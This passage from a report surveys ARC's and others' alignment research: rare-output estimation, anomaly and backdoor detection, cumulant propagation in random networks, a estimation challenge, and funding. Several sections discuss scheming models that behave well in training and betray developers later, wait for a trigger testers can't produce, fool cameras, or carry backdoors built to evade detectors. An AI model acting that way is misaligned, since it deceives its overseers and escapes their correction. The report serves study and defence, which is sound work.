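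The inputs came from eight random sources, including hexadecimal digits, fragments of Python code, English words and Spanish words. Each source generated its tokens independently, so the texts were mostly nonsense. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four sources and kept the other four for the final test. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each source. They selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model, few enough that simple sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

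Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a new source that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. If an input x has probability p(x) under the original source and q(x) under the new one, each input that produces "tree" counts as p(x)/q(x), and all others count as zero. The estimate is the average of these values. Suppose "tree" has a probability of one in a million, and the new source makes the inputs that produce it 10,000 times as common. About one draw in 100 then produces "tree" and counts as 1/10,000, so the average is again one in a million.

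The simpler version adjusts the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token tends to raise the model's score for "tree". The Metropolis–Hastings version changes one token at a time within a whole text, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which doesn't search for inputs that produce the target token. It records the model's activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to rare ones. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) does this with the presumption of independence:

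1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations just before the output.
2. Find the direction in which the smallest change, relative to normal variation, would make the model choose the target token.
3. Split each set of activations into a part along that direction and a remainder, in such a way that the two are uncorrelated.
4. Treat the two parts as independent, and combine the first part from every input with the remainder from every input. This turns n real examples into n² artificial ones, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 inputs.
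5. Calculate the share of these in which the target token wins.

QLD helps most when both parts contribute equally to the outcome. It would then need about 10,000 inputs to detect an event with a probability of one in 100 million. The fourth method, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

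p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where lower is better. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. An estimate of zero would score infinitely badly, so they first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. The table shows the average scores over the eight sources.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
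|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods beat QLD at every model size. QLD came first in only one of the 24 combinations of model and source, Spanish words with the one-layer model.

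### Why the result was awkward for ARC

Importance sampling works by finding inputs that trigger the behaviour. Training a model against those inputs is essentially adversarial training, which developers already use. ARC wanted heuristic explanations because they might work where such a search fails. In ARC's first experiment on language models, the method based on its theory did better than guessing but worse than importance sampling.

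When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more inputs, its score improved but levelled off before matching that of importance sampling. They concluded that the independence assumption was at fault. Two uncorrelated quantities can still be related, for instance if both tend to be extreme on the same inputs.

Wu and Hilton defended the approach with an example in which searching is hopeless. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a 256-bit code. Nobody knows how to find an input that gives a particular code, but treating each bit as a fair coin flip gives the code's probability, 1 in 2²⁵⁶. QLD was also a crude attempt, since it uses only the activations just before the output. In the talk, Hilton said that ARC hoped for methods that make much more use of the layers between input and output.

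So the experiment counts against one simple method much more than against the theory, which hadn't predicted that QLD would win. But ARC still had no evidence from language models that the theory was useful, and a win would have provided the first. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, wrote in a post also titled *Low probability estimation* that the paper "ultimately presents a negative result for our methods".

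The ranking depended partly on the scoring. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without the fitted adjustment, which nobody could use in practice because it requires the true probabilities. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD never returned zero, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

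Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that works on activations and breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. An event with a probability of one in 100 million, for example, can be split into eight steps that each have a probability of one in ten. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method scored best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, QLD did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. Methods based on activations therefore look more competitive than they did in 2024. The new method still relies on an approximate description of how activations vary, which sometimes led to estimates that were far too low.

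### Other groups' experiments on anomaly detection

ARC left most experiments on mechanistic anomaly detection to others. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to behave differently depending on a name in the prompt. The models answered correctly when the name came from one group, such as Alice, and used a faulty rule of thumb when it came from another, such as Bob. The researchers trained detectors on easy questions with Alice-type names as examples of normal behaviour, then tested whether the detectors could flag Bob-type behaviour on harder questions with new names.

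The researchers measured the probability that a detector rates a random abnormal case as more anomalous than a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. One detector, which also used the test cases without labels showing which were abnormal, averaged 0.94 on Mistral but only 0.79 on Llama. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, every average score was below 0.8 and many were close to chance. No detector worked well across all models and tasks. Detection had been easier in an earlier version with only two names, probably because the detectors could pick up the name itself.

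Results on backdoors are better. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, inserted during training, that changes how a model behaves. In 2022 ARC recommended backdoors as a clean test, especially if the attacker could design the backdoor after seeing the detection method. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) covers language models with a simple trigger, a trigger that depends on context, and a backdoor designed to evade detectors that read activations. Its method, which doesn't depend on activation patterns, achieved near-perfect detection overall and perfect detection of the evasive backdoor.

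None of these detectors uses a heuristic explanation, so the experiments test whether the task is feasible but not whether ARC's theory is right. Backdoors are an easy case because someone deliberately gave the model two different mechanisms. A model that deceives people might use the same mechanism throughout.

### Matolcsi's account of the obstacles

Matolcsi raised this possibility in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), part of a series of posts written after leaving ARC. A scheming model behaves well in training because that helps it gain power, and it may later betray its developers for the same reason. In a sense, then, the betrayal happens for "the usual reason." If ARC defines that phrase narrowly enough to catch the betrayal, harmless novelties will set off false alarms. Suppose a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI defends the diamond with a swarm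 of its own. The diamond is safe, but nothing like this happened in the training examples. Matolcsi expected false alarms even when a robber used a new kind of drill, while colleagues thought it would take something more outlandish. They couldn't settle this because nobody had an algorithm to test.

ARC's idea for telling harmless novelties from tampering was to check whether the cameras would still agree if the AI carried out only half of its plan. If the plan was to deceive the cameras, one may show the diamond while another shows an empty vault. Half of an honest plan might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi liked this idea but noted that it fails if the robber is also tampering with the cameras. An honest AI would defend them all, so half of its defence would also leave some cameras fooled and others not. ARC acknowledged the problem and had no solution.

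Matolcsi was even less hopeful about low probability estimation. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about eight of a trillion prompts. But unkind prompts may often be untrue as well, and because that correlation depends on the people who write prompts, studying the weights isn't guaranteed to reveal it. ARC answered that it only needs to estimate such probabilities as well as the model does, but after more than a year at ARC, Matolcsi still couldn't say what that meant.

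A scheming model could also wait for a signal that testers can't produce. For example, it might behave well until it sees the prime factors of an enormous number that people won't be able to factor for years. Test inputs created now would almost certainly not contain those factors, so even a perfect estimate of the probability of misbehavior would be too small to train against.

Matolcsi's greatest concern was what ARC calls empirical regularities. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because that is how people write, and nothing in its weights explains this further. But if ARC accepts some patterns without explanation, it needs a reason not to accept "the model behaves well when we ask it to" in the same way. Matolcsi put the chance that the full plan would work at about zero, and reported that colleagues usually said 10–20%. Matolcsi still thought the work might produce useful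 techniques, particularly from anomaly detection.

### Should heuristic explanations be the foundation?

Another critic objected to the structure of the whole agenda. In late 2024, the Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* presented a diagram in which heuristic explanations support anomaly detection and low probability estimation, which in turn support alignment. A commenter on an alignment forum thought independence was well worth studying but saw no evidence that everything else should rest on it. The commenter compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from cellular automata, systems like the Game of Life that can be interesting without being the foundation of physics.

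The commenter wanted ARC to work with other interpretability researchers on improving the assumptions they already make. For instance, someone could ask which features an image generator treats as random when it draws a cat's fur. According to the commenter, quantum field theory developed this way, with physicists noticing regularities in real materials and working out the mathematics from there.

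An ARC researcher called this probably the best critique of the agenda so far, and agreed that ARC had focused too much on one specific kind of explanation, though its work was already becoming broader. But the researcher defended the search for a mathematical theory, partly because existing interpretability had rarely beaten simpler methods at practical tasks. The critic replied that, by this standard, Darwin would have deserved no credit until someone used evolution to breed better crops. ARC's record was no better by this standard, since importance sampling had just outperformed QLD.

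ARC supported Matolcsi in writing the criticisms and links to them on its blog. One of its researchers first replied that ARC could postpone dealing with empirical regularities until it had a working notion of explanation, but later agreed that no realistic application could avoid them. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) answers more clearly by treating facts about the world differently from facts about the model. Training has shaped the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has shaped the world that way. ARC can therefore use samples to learn how often people ask for homework help, as long as it deduces the model's behaviour from the model's structure.

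On this view, "the model behaves well when we ask it to" is a fact about the model that ARC has to explain. This answers Matolcsi's objection in principle but makes ARC's task larger, because it can no longer treat any part of the model's own calculations as a brute fact. According to the same update, nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold. ARC now concentrates on estimation, guided by the matching sampling principle, its conjecture that deductive estimates can be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same computing time.

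## ARC's move to small and random networks

In 2025, after its experiment on rare outputs in small language models, ARC turned to networks simple enough that its researchers could make exact claims about them and check those claims. Most of these networks had never been trained. Timaeus moved in the opposite direction, from toy networks to language models.

Until then, ARC had wanted to estimate quantities by deduction but had no standard for deciding when an estimate was good enough, as it explained in *Competing with sampling*. It now had random sampling as a standard. Anyone can estimate a network's average output by running it on random inputs, so a method based on understanding the network should do at least as well with the same amount of computing.

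### Why rare failures call for something better than sampling

Developers could build a detector that reads a model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. They could then train the model to lower the detector's average result, while a second process searches for kinds of input that raise it. A model smarter than the detector might fool it, which ARC hopes to prevent through anomaly detection. The average is also very hard to estimate when catastrophes are rare.

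ARC's example is a catastrophe detector that returns 1 only when three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and the structure of the model shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is therefore 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸, and developers would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see one. If they knew the structure, they could estimate each of the three probabilities with about a million inputs, or about 3 million in total, and multiply the results.

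Real networks will have far more complicated structure than small or random ones. ARC expects a full explanation of a real network to be perhaps as large as the network and no easier for a person to read, so an algorithm would have to use it.

### The matching sampling principle

Averaging a network's output over N random inputs gives an expected squared error of Var/N, where Var is the variance of the output. ARC writes 1/N as ε². In its first version, the matching sampling principle (MSP) says that every kind of network has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has a short explanation, such that for any ε:

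1. The estimator takes no longer than about 1/ε² forward passes. (A forward pass is one run of the network on one input.)
2. Its squared error is at most ε² × Var.
3. It is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, for instance, the estimator can take as long as about 10,000 forward passes, and its typical error must be at most 1% of the output's standard deviation.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's overview, illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers at random and 520 score +1. Their scores total 40, so a sampling estimate of the average score is 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator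 could instead presume that both scores are equally common and that the scores are independent of one another. It would add up the 1,000 known scores and count the rest as zero, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The true average is very close to zero, so the second estimate is much closer.

If the presumption were false, the second estimate could be very inaccurate. ARC claims that someone could then point out the structure that makes the presumption false, and the estimator could account for it. The rule is meant for models that might behave well when observed, since a sample of their behaviour would be misleading.

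Deduction may not always be able to keep up with sampling. ARC describes a circuit with 100 input bits that seems likely to output 1 half the time but does so 49% of the time. Sampling would reveal the difference after about 10,000 inputs. One possible cause of the difference is that different parts of the circuit reuse an input. If we treat "A and B" and "B and C" as independent, both are true with probability 1/16, but the correct probability is 1/8 because B appears twice. An explanation can account for the shared input.

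Alternatively, the output may depend on only ten of the bits and be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only needs to list those ten bits, and the estimator can try every combination. If it has time for just 512, it can assume that the rest are evenly split between 0 and 1, which is only slightly better than sampling. Cases like this are why the principle is only that the estimator can match sampling. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

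The first version of the principle has a loophole, since someone could write the average output into the explanation and the estimator could copy it. To close this, ARC gives the network a second input, a random context c, which the explanation can't depend on. If G is the estimate and M(c, x) is the network's output, the accuracy condition becomes

E_c[(G − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))],

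where E_c and E_x are averages over contexts and over ordinary inputs. A context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, each with its own answer, and an explanation no larger than the network has no room for them all. ARC asks only for accuracy on average over contexts, because a few contexts might encode arbitrarily hard problems.

ARC also has a stronger version in which a second process builds the explanation while the network trains, because an explanation is useful only if someone can find it. If this process took as much computation as training, the total would double. ARC doubts that anyone could find the explanation by analysing only the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing more than its inputs and outputs do, and weights could in principle be scrambled in the same way.

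### Cumulant propagation, layer by layer

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) presents an algorithm that is more efficient than sampling for wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. In each layer, an MLP multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and applies ReLU to each result. The algorithm takes the weights of one particular network and estimates the network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve, without running the network on any of them.

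It does this by tracking cumulants, which summarise how activations vary together. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant is the average product of three activations' deviations from their averages. If the activations jointly follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), all cumulants above the second order are zero, so the higher orders measure how far the activations are from Gaussian.

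1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. At each matrix multiplication, update the cumulants exactly. If μ is the list of averages, Σ is the table of covariances and W is the matrix, they become Wμ and WΣWᵀ. Third-order cumulants need three copies of W, and so on.
3. At each ReLU step, approximate ReLU with a series of polynomials chosen to fit well under a bell curve. Use the series to calculate the new cumulants, up to some maximum order K, and ignore the rest.
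4. Repeat to the last layer and report the averages.

A small network shows what each order contributes. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer computes h₁ = ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁), and the output is ReLU(3h₁ − h₂). Both h₁ and h₂ have mean 0.40 and variance 0.34, so 3h₁ − h₂ has mean 0.80. Its variance would be 3.41 if h₁ and h₂ were independent, but both depend on x₁, and their covariance of 0.18 lowers the variance to 2.33. The distribution is also skewed, which the third-order cumulants measure.

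| What the calculation includes | Estimated average output |
|---|---|
| Averages and variances | 1.20 |
| Covariance as well | 1.09 |
| Third-order cumulants as well | 1.02 |
| Exact answer | 0.90 |

The estimates improve slowly because the network has only two units in its first layer. In a wide network, each unit's input is the sum of many small contributions, so its distribution is much closer to a bell curve.

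Width also helps by shrinking the covariances between units. In a network with n units per layer, two different units typically have a covariance of about 1/√n, or 1/16 when n is 256. The series for the covariance after ReLU contains higher and higher powers of this number, so the later terms soon become negligible. A unit's variance doesn't shrink with width, so cutting its series short would leave an error however wide the network was. Wu and colleagues therefore separately treat cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once. When they removed this adjustment and a related one, the error stopped falling as the network got wider.

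With both adjustments, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of layers, and when ε² is no larger than about 1/n², their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the algorithm's advantage grows with width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions but not ReLU, and it doesn't establish how wide a network has to be before the algorithm becomes faster than sampling.

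They therefore ran the algorithm on ReLU networks of width 256, using five sets of random weights, and obtained the reference answers from about 17 billion random inputs. The table compares squared errors for the same number of arithmetic operations.

| Hidden layers | Best versions of the algorithm against sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
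| 8 | Worse once they track fourth-order cumulants |

Spreading the inputs more evenly, a standard improvement on sampling, gained at most a factor of about ten. However, ARC's algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised its code, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

Wu and colleagues also returned to rare events. For networks with four hidden layers, they estimated how often the input to a unit in the last hidden layer exceeds 3. Using about as much computing as it takes to sample 5,695 inputs, their algorithm had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of around one in 570,000. Sampling with the same amount of computing is worse than guessing zero. The algorithm beat all the alternatives they tried until the probabilities fell to nearly one in 57 million.

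ARC's theory hadn't produced a win like this in language models, where importance sampling did better. But these networks are random and their inputs follow a known formula, which makes the problem much easier. The losses at eight layers aren't strong evidence against the MSP either, since the MSP is only the claim that some good estimator exists. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, or for a narrow network when the required error is very small.

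### From random weights to trained ones

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so an algorithm for random networks would be the base case. The inductive step would be a procedure for updating the explanation each time training changes the weights.

When a contestant in ARC's later competition asked what this bet was based on, ARC cited cases where the principle seems to hold, a lack of convincing counterexamples and more abstract philosophical reasoning. It also argued that trained networks keep all the messiness of random ones and add structure. Interpretability researchers often explain part of a behaviour but are left with many details they can't make sense of, so they can't tell whether those details matter. ARC would like to understand the messiness first. If that is impossible, it wants to find out soon and give up on the project.

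Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work on trained networks in its current form. Training can make a few high-order cumulants very important, while the algorithm keeps only the low orders. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspects that an explanation could help identify which ones to track. One idea is to describe a more structured random process that could plausibly have produced the trained weights, and then treat the weights as a typical result of that process. ARC thinks this idea won't work exactly as first stated.

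ARC first tried to explain a trained network in 2025. The network was an MLP with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. ARC planned to approximate the value just before the final activation function by a polynomial in the inputs, and to include the polynomial's coefficients in the explanation. The value's average, variance and higher cumulants are then infinite sums of products of these coefficients. ARC believed that a second process could learn the coefficients during training. ARC could calculate the sums by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but it was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme cases. It reported substantial theoretical progress but no measurements, and said that even a complete solution might be slower than sampling in practice.

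Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network. A "student" network with 8 units per layer learned to imitate a random "teacher" network with 16. Gradient descent used a mechanistic estimate of the average difference between their outputs instead of examples. The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. Wu and colleagues suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the student's weights stopped being random.

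### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In the summer of 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd invited outsiders to improve on these results. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC conceded that its methods break down as networks get deeper, but was very confident that someone could improve them. Contestants had to estimate the average activations in the last layer of random MLPs within a fixed computing budget, and ARC encouraged them to use language models. They could use any method, including sampling, though ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

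| Round | Units per layer | Layers | Leading methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | Third-order cumulant propagation combined with trained networks |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | Mostly variations on sampling |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | Not announced |

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced $50,000 in prizes for the 32-layer round, and Phase 2 added $100,000. After sampling did best in Phase 1, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). They still expected 16 layers to be difficult.

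In *A technique census of Phase 1*, one contestant surveyed the published entries with help from a language model. Several of the best documented entries ran the network on up to 66,048 inputs pointing in carefully spaced directions. These methods aren't mechanistic in ARC's sense, because they assume that other inputs behave like the chosen ones. The survey covers only a fraction of the field, since most teams published nothing. The organisers removed two scores that were far better than any published method could explain.

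The most interesting entry for ARC was a new version of cumulant propagation that keeps a compressed summary of the fourth-order cumulants. At 32 layers, its error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method and 48% lower than that of the fourth-order method, with roughly 1/200 of the fourth-order method's computation. But its error was still almost eight times that of the carefully spaced inputs on the same networks. The same team had more success with a hybrid that ran the network on spaced inputs, compared the averages at the ninth layer with ones calculated from cumulants, and used the differences to correct the final estimate. The correction reduced the error by about 18%.

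So in deep networks, ARC's approach currently helps sampling more than it replaces it. Better algorithms could change that, and contestants had only weeks to find them. Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and a contestant expected the winners to be announced on 15 November. AIcrowd doesn't appear to have published final results for either phase by early December.

### What ARC says is missing

Even a perfect estimator for random networks would leave most of ARC's plan undone. The next step is to notice structure as training adds it and use it to improve the estimate. *A Mike's-Eye View* says ARC has yet to work out even one interesting example of this step completely. It says good toy examples would be a big win, and continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".

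ARC lets its estimators learn about the outside world from examples, but it has spent very little time on how they would do this with real data. The overview describes a simple case in which the inputs follow a bell curve with a known variance but an unknown average. Suppose the variance is 1 and the average is really 0, so that an input exceeds 3 about once in 740 times. With 1,000 examples, we would expect to see one or two such inputs, so counting them gives a very rough estimate of that frequency. If we instead use the examples to estimate the average and calculate the frequency from the bell curve, the typical error is only about 10%. This works because we knew the shape of the distribution in advance. ARC thinks more complicated cases have become well-defined technical problems, but it hasn't worked through them.

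Anomaly detection remains a low priority at ARC, and according to the overview, probably no one there can say how it would work. The overview describes work on a mathematical definition of good behaviour as even more neglected. Developers need such a definition to train a model against an estimate of how badly it will behave. ARC has hardly worked on one recently and may not be able to test any ideas about it for years.

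### Christiano's return

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, planning to spend most of the next six months on its research agenda. Jacob Hilton stayed on as vice president of research. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Many of these methods could fail together, because if very capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers set up the training, every attempt to shape what they learn will fail. Christiano considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup and argues that people should develop it before they need it.

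The plan rests on two bets. The first is that everything a computer calculates has a good explanation, which is a form of the no-coincidence principle. For example, if simulated billiard balls keep gathering on one side of the table, somebody can eventually work out why. A language model's success rate on random mathematics problems is just as clear a result, but currently nobody can predict it without running the model. Christiano thinks that language models differ from billiard balls only in complexity, and that the first bet is very likely right.

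The second bet is that explaining a behaviour isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and explained patterns by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex behaviour, so perhaps it can also find the explanations. Christiano gives this less than even odds. ARC also has the least evidence on this bet, since random networks contain no learned behaviour to explain.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. That would mean explaining trained models automatically and efficiently, handling real-world data, and answering questions about a model's behaviour that can't be answered by sampling. His estimate is at the bottom of the 10–20% range that Matolcsi heard from colleagues. Christiano expects a few years of work at ARC to cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for instance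 from 20% to 19.6%.

In the comments on the post, Christiano also gave one of the main arguments against such a project. Existing methods may well be good enough in principle, and developers aren't yet making full use of them. If AI does take over, it could easily be because people applied those methods badly, which ARC's research would do little to prevent.

Christiano calls the current agenda a specific and falsifiable bet. If it is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. He doesn't say what result would settle the question, although a continued lack of toy examples would be an obvious candidate. He had published the post by late August 2026, so the period runs well into 2027. In mid-November, the newest entry on ARC's blog was still the overview that listed those missing pieces.

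## Deadlines, funding and careers as causes

If outside pressure moved these programs towards experiments, their projects should have changed when the researchers' forecasts, funding or jobs changed. The dates of the main grants are public, and several of the researchers have written about how much time they think is left.

### Two responses to short timelines

In its review of 2024, Timaeus wrote that it had diversified its research to be useful across a range of AI timelines. It planned to finish its first two safety applications by April 2025 and expected better-founded ways of choosing training data to take two years or more. The near-term projects would let researchers test their techniques on real systems and learn from today's models. Timaeus also hoped practical results would give it the credibility to influence how companies develop more advanced AI.

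Timelines affected which projects Timaeus chose, but they didn't displace its theoretical work, since Timaeus planned to release a series of foundational papers in the same months.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues for starting on theory now because time is short. If existing alignment methods break down, people could try to delay the most dangerous systems, but he expects this to gain months or years rather than decades. Even after dramatic evidence of danger, a four-year delay seems to him less likely than not. During the delay, immediate threats would occupy most people. AI systems might still produce conceptual research that looks good but is flawed, and people would struggle to check unfamiliar solutions quickly enough to rely on them. Researchers who had done the thinking in advance would be much better placed to use the time.

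Christiano would not rely on waiting to see how current methods fail in the hope that the failures suggest a remedy. He thinks a model that hacks into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to earn reward differs mainly in capability from one that tries to take over the US government. He also thinks his 2016 essay on the likely form of advanced AI still describes AI in 2026 well, and he expects smaller changes between now and broadly superhuman AI than in those ten years.

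This reply seems too strong in one respect. Recent evidence has strengthened Christiano's own belief that training may produce reward-seeking models, so observation still helps show which problem a theory has to solve. Christiano also doesn't want most researchers to do what ARC does. He says in a footnote that the large majority of alignment work should build scientific understanding, with a little effort reserved for fundamentally new methods.

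The usual argument against theory is that it is slow. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) concedes that fundamental research often takes years or decades to produce usable techniques. Those techniques could still arrive in time if AI takes many years to become dangerously capable, if society decides to slow AI down, or if AI systems do much of the research themselves. Wentworth and Lorell, who have kept working on foundations, also rely on AI systems doing much of the research.

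Short timelines led Timaeus to add practical projects but led Christiano to return to theory, so they aren't by themselves a reason to choose experiments. An explanation of why a program changed direction also has to include what its researchers thought would happen if they waited.

### What the funders paid for

Open Philanthropy, which later renamed itself Coefficient Giving, is by far the largest funder of AI safety research. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates that it gave $400 million in 2025, about 70% of the total for the eleven funders listed, and will give about $1 billion in 2026. These figures are best guesses and may count some money twice, because funders also give to one another. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) reports that Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. Because Open Philanthropy provides so much of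 the funding, its preferences could shape the whole field.

Open Philanthropy was looking to fund experiments before two of the four programs existed. Its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, with a deadline in January 2022, was open only to projects that worked with deep learning systems. It offered up to $1 million over two years for work on measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability and truthful AI.

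But Open Philanthropy also paid for theory. It recommended $265,000 for ARC in March 2022, two years before ARC's first experiment on a trained network, and another $1.25 million over two years that November. Both grants were for general support, so ARC could decide how to use the money. As of November 2025, Open Philanthropy listed no other grants to ARC.

The 2025 call was much larger. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million in five months and described 21 research areas. It marked eight as favourites and warned that three would face a high bar. Only two areas came under the heading "Trust from first principles":

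- **Estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internal structure.** This was one of the eight favourites. It built directly on Wu and Hilton's paper from ARC and invited new methods for the same benchmarks.
- **The theory of inductive biases,** meaning the kinds of solution that training tends to find. One suggested project was to investigate how real deep learning differs from the idealised learners of singular learning theory.

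Theory also had a place in some other areas, such as the study of toy models. In its detailed guide to the call, Coefficient Giving says that thorough experiments are usually a more sensible way to answer questions about today's language models than mathematics. It makes an exception for questions that experiments can't settle, such as what a model would do on every possible input. Theorists who applied for funding to study inductive biases had to check that real networks don't commonly violate their claims, and Coefficient Giving preferred that they test those claims on language models as early as possible.

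The funder set a high bar for foundational research on agency. According to the guide, the topic has had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and the funder might lack the expertise to recognise a good proposal. Much of Wentworth and Lorell's work would probably fall into this category. The call didn't divide the $40 million between areas, so it doesn't show how much theorists received.

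The UK government's AI Security Institute was more welcoming to theory. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, and Resolution later put it at £30 million. The institute chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, in fields including mathematics, learning theory and economics. In one project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method designed to reach solutions with known probabilities. If the method works at scale, it could avoid a problem that singular learning theory has with ordinary training, which is that nobody can say which solution the network will reach.

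About £5.6 million of the total came from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives a reason much like Christiano's, that someone should be doing foundational work in case today's dominant methods don't scale.

The largest grant went to Resolution, a theory-led organisation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160m commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to the week of 10 July 2026 and quotes Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, calling the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Resolution's base funding of $108 million, excluding a conditional $52 million, is more than 40 times Timaeus's total funding for 2025.

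| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Open Philanthropy | ARC | $265,000 |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | ARC | $1.25 million over two years |
| August 2023 | Manifund donors | Timaeus | $143,000 |
| Late 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Timaeus | $455,000 |
| 2024 | Manifund donors | Timaeus | $80,680 |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Timaeus | $1.557 million |
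| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Resolution | $108 million, plus $52 million with conditions |

### Did the money come first?

In ARC's case, the funder seems to have followed the researchers' lead. Wu and Hilton published their experiment on rare outputs in 2024. The following year, Open Philanthropy made the topic one of its favourites and offered to fund new methods on ARC's own benchmark. ARC moved away from language models just after that offer. If it had been chasing grants, it would more likely have continued the work.

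Timaeus also planned experiments before it had much money. At its launch in October 2023, it described a "full stack" approach that ran from pure mathematics to machine learning experiments. Its only research funding until then was $143,000 from donors on Manifund, a platform for small and fast grants. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) quotes Hoogland as saying that this money let the group start months earlier. Timaeus moved to models with billions of parameters in 2024, before its first seven-figure support, which Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) dates to January 2025.

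Money had a clearer effect on which applications Timaeus pursued. In 2024, with about six months of funding left, it asked donors for $670,000 in Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*. The proposal offered four projects on practical safety problems and received 12% of the sum. In August 2026 Hoogland reported what had become of them:

| Proposed project | Outcome |
|---|---|
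| An evaluation based on how a model works inside | Became the project on memorised answers, which Timaeus never published; some ideas went into a paper on compression that AISI funded |
| Detecting backdoors | Timaeus built no detector; someone else independently did a similar project with Bayesian influence functions |
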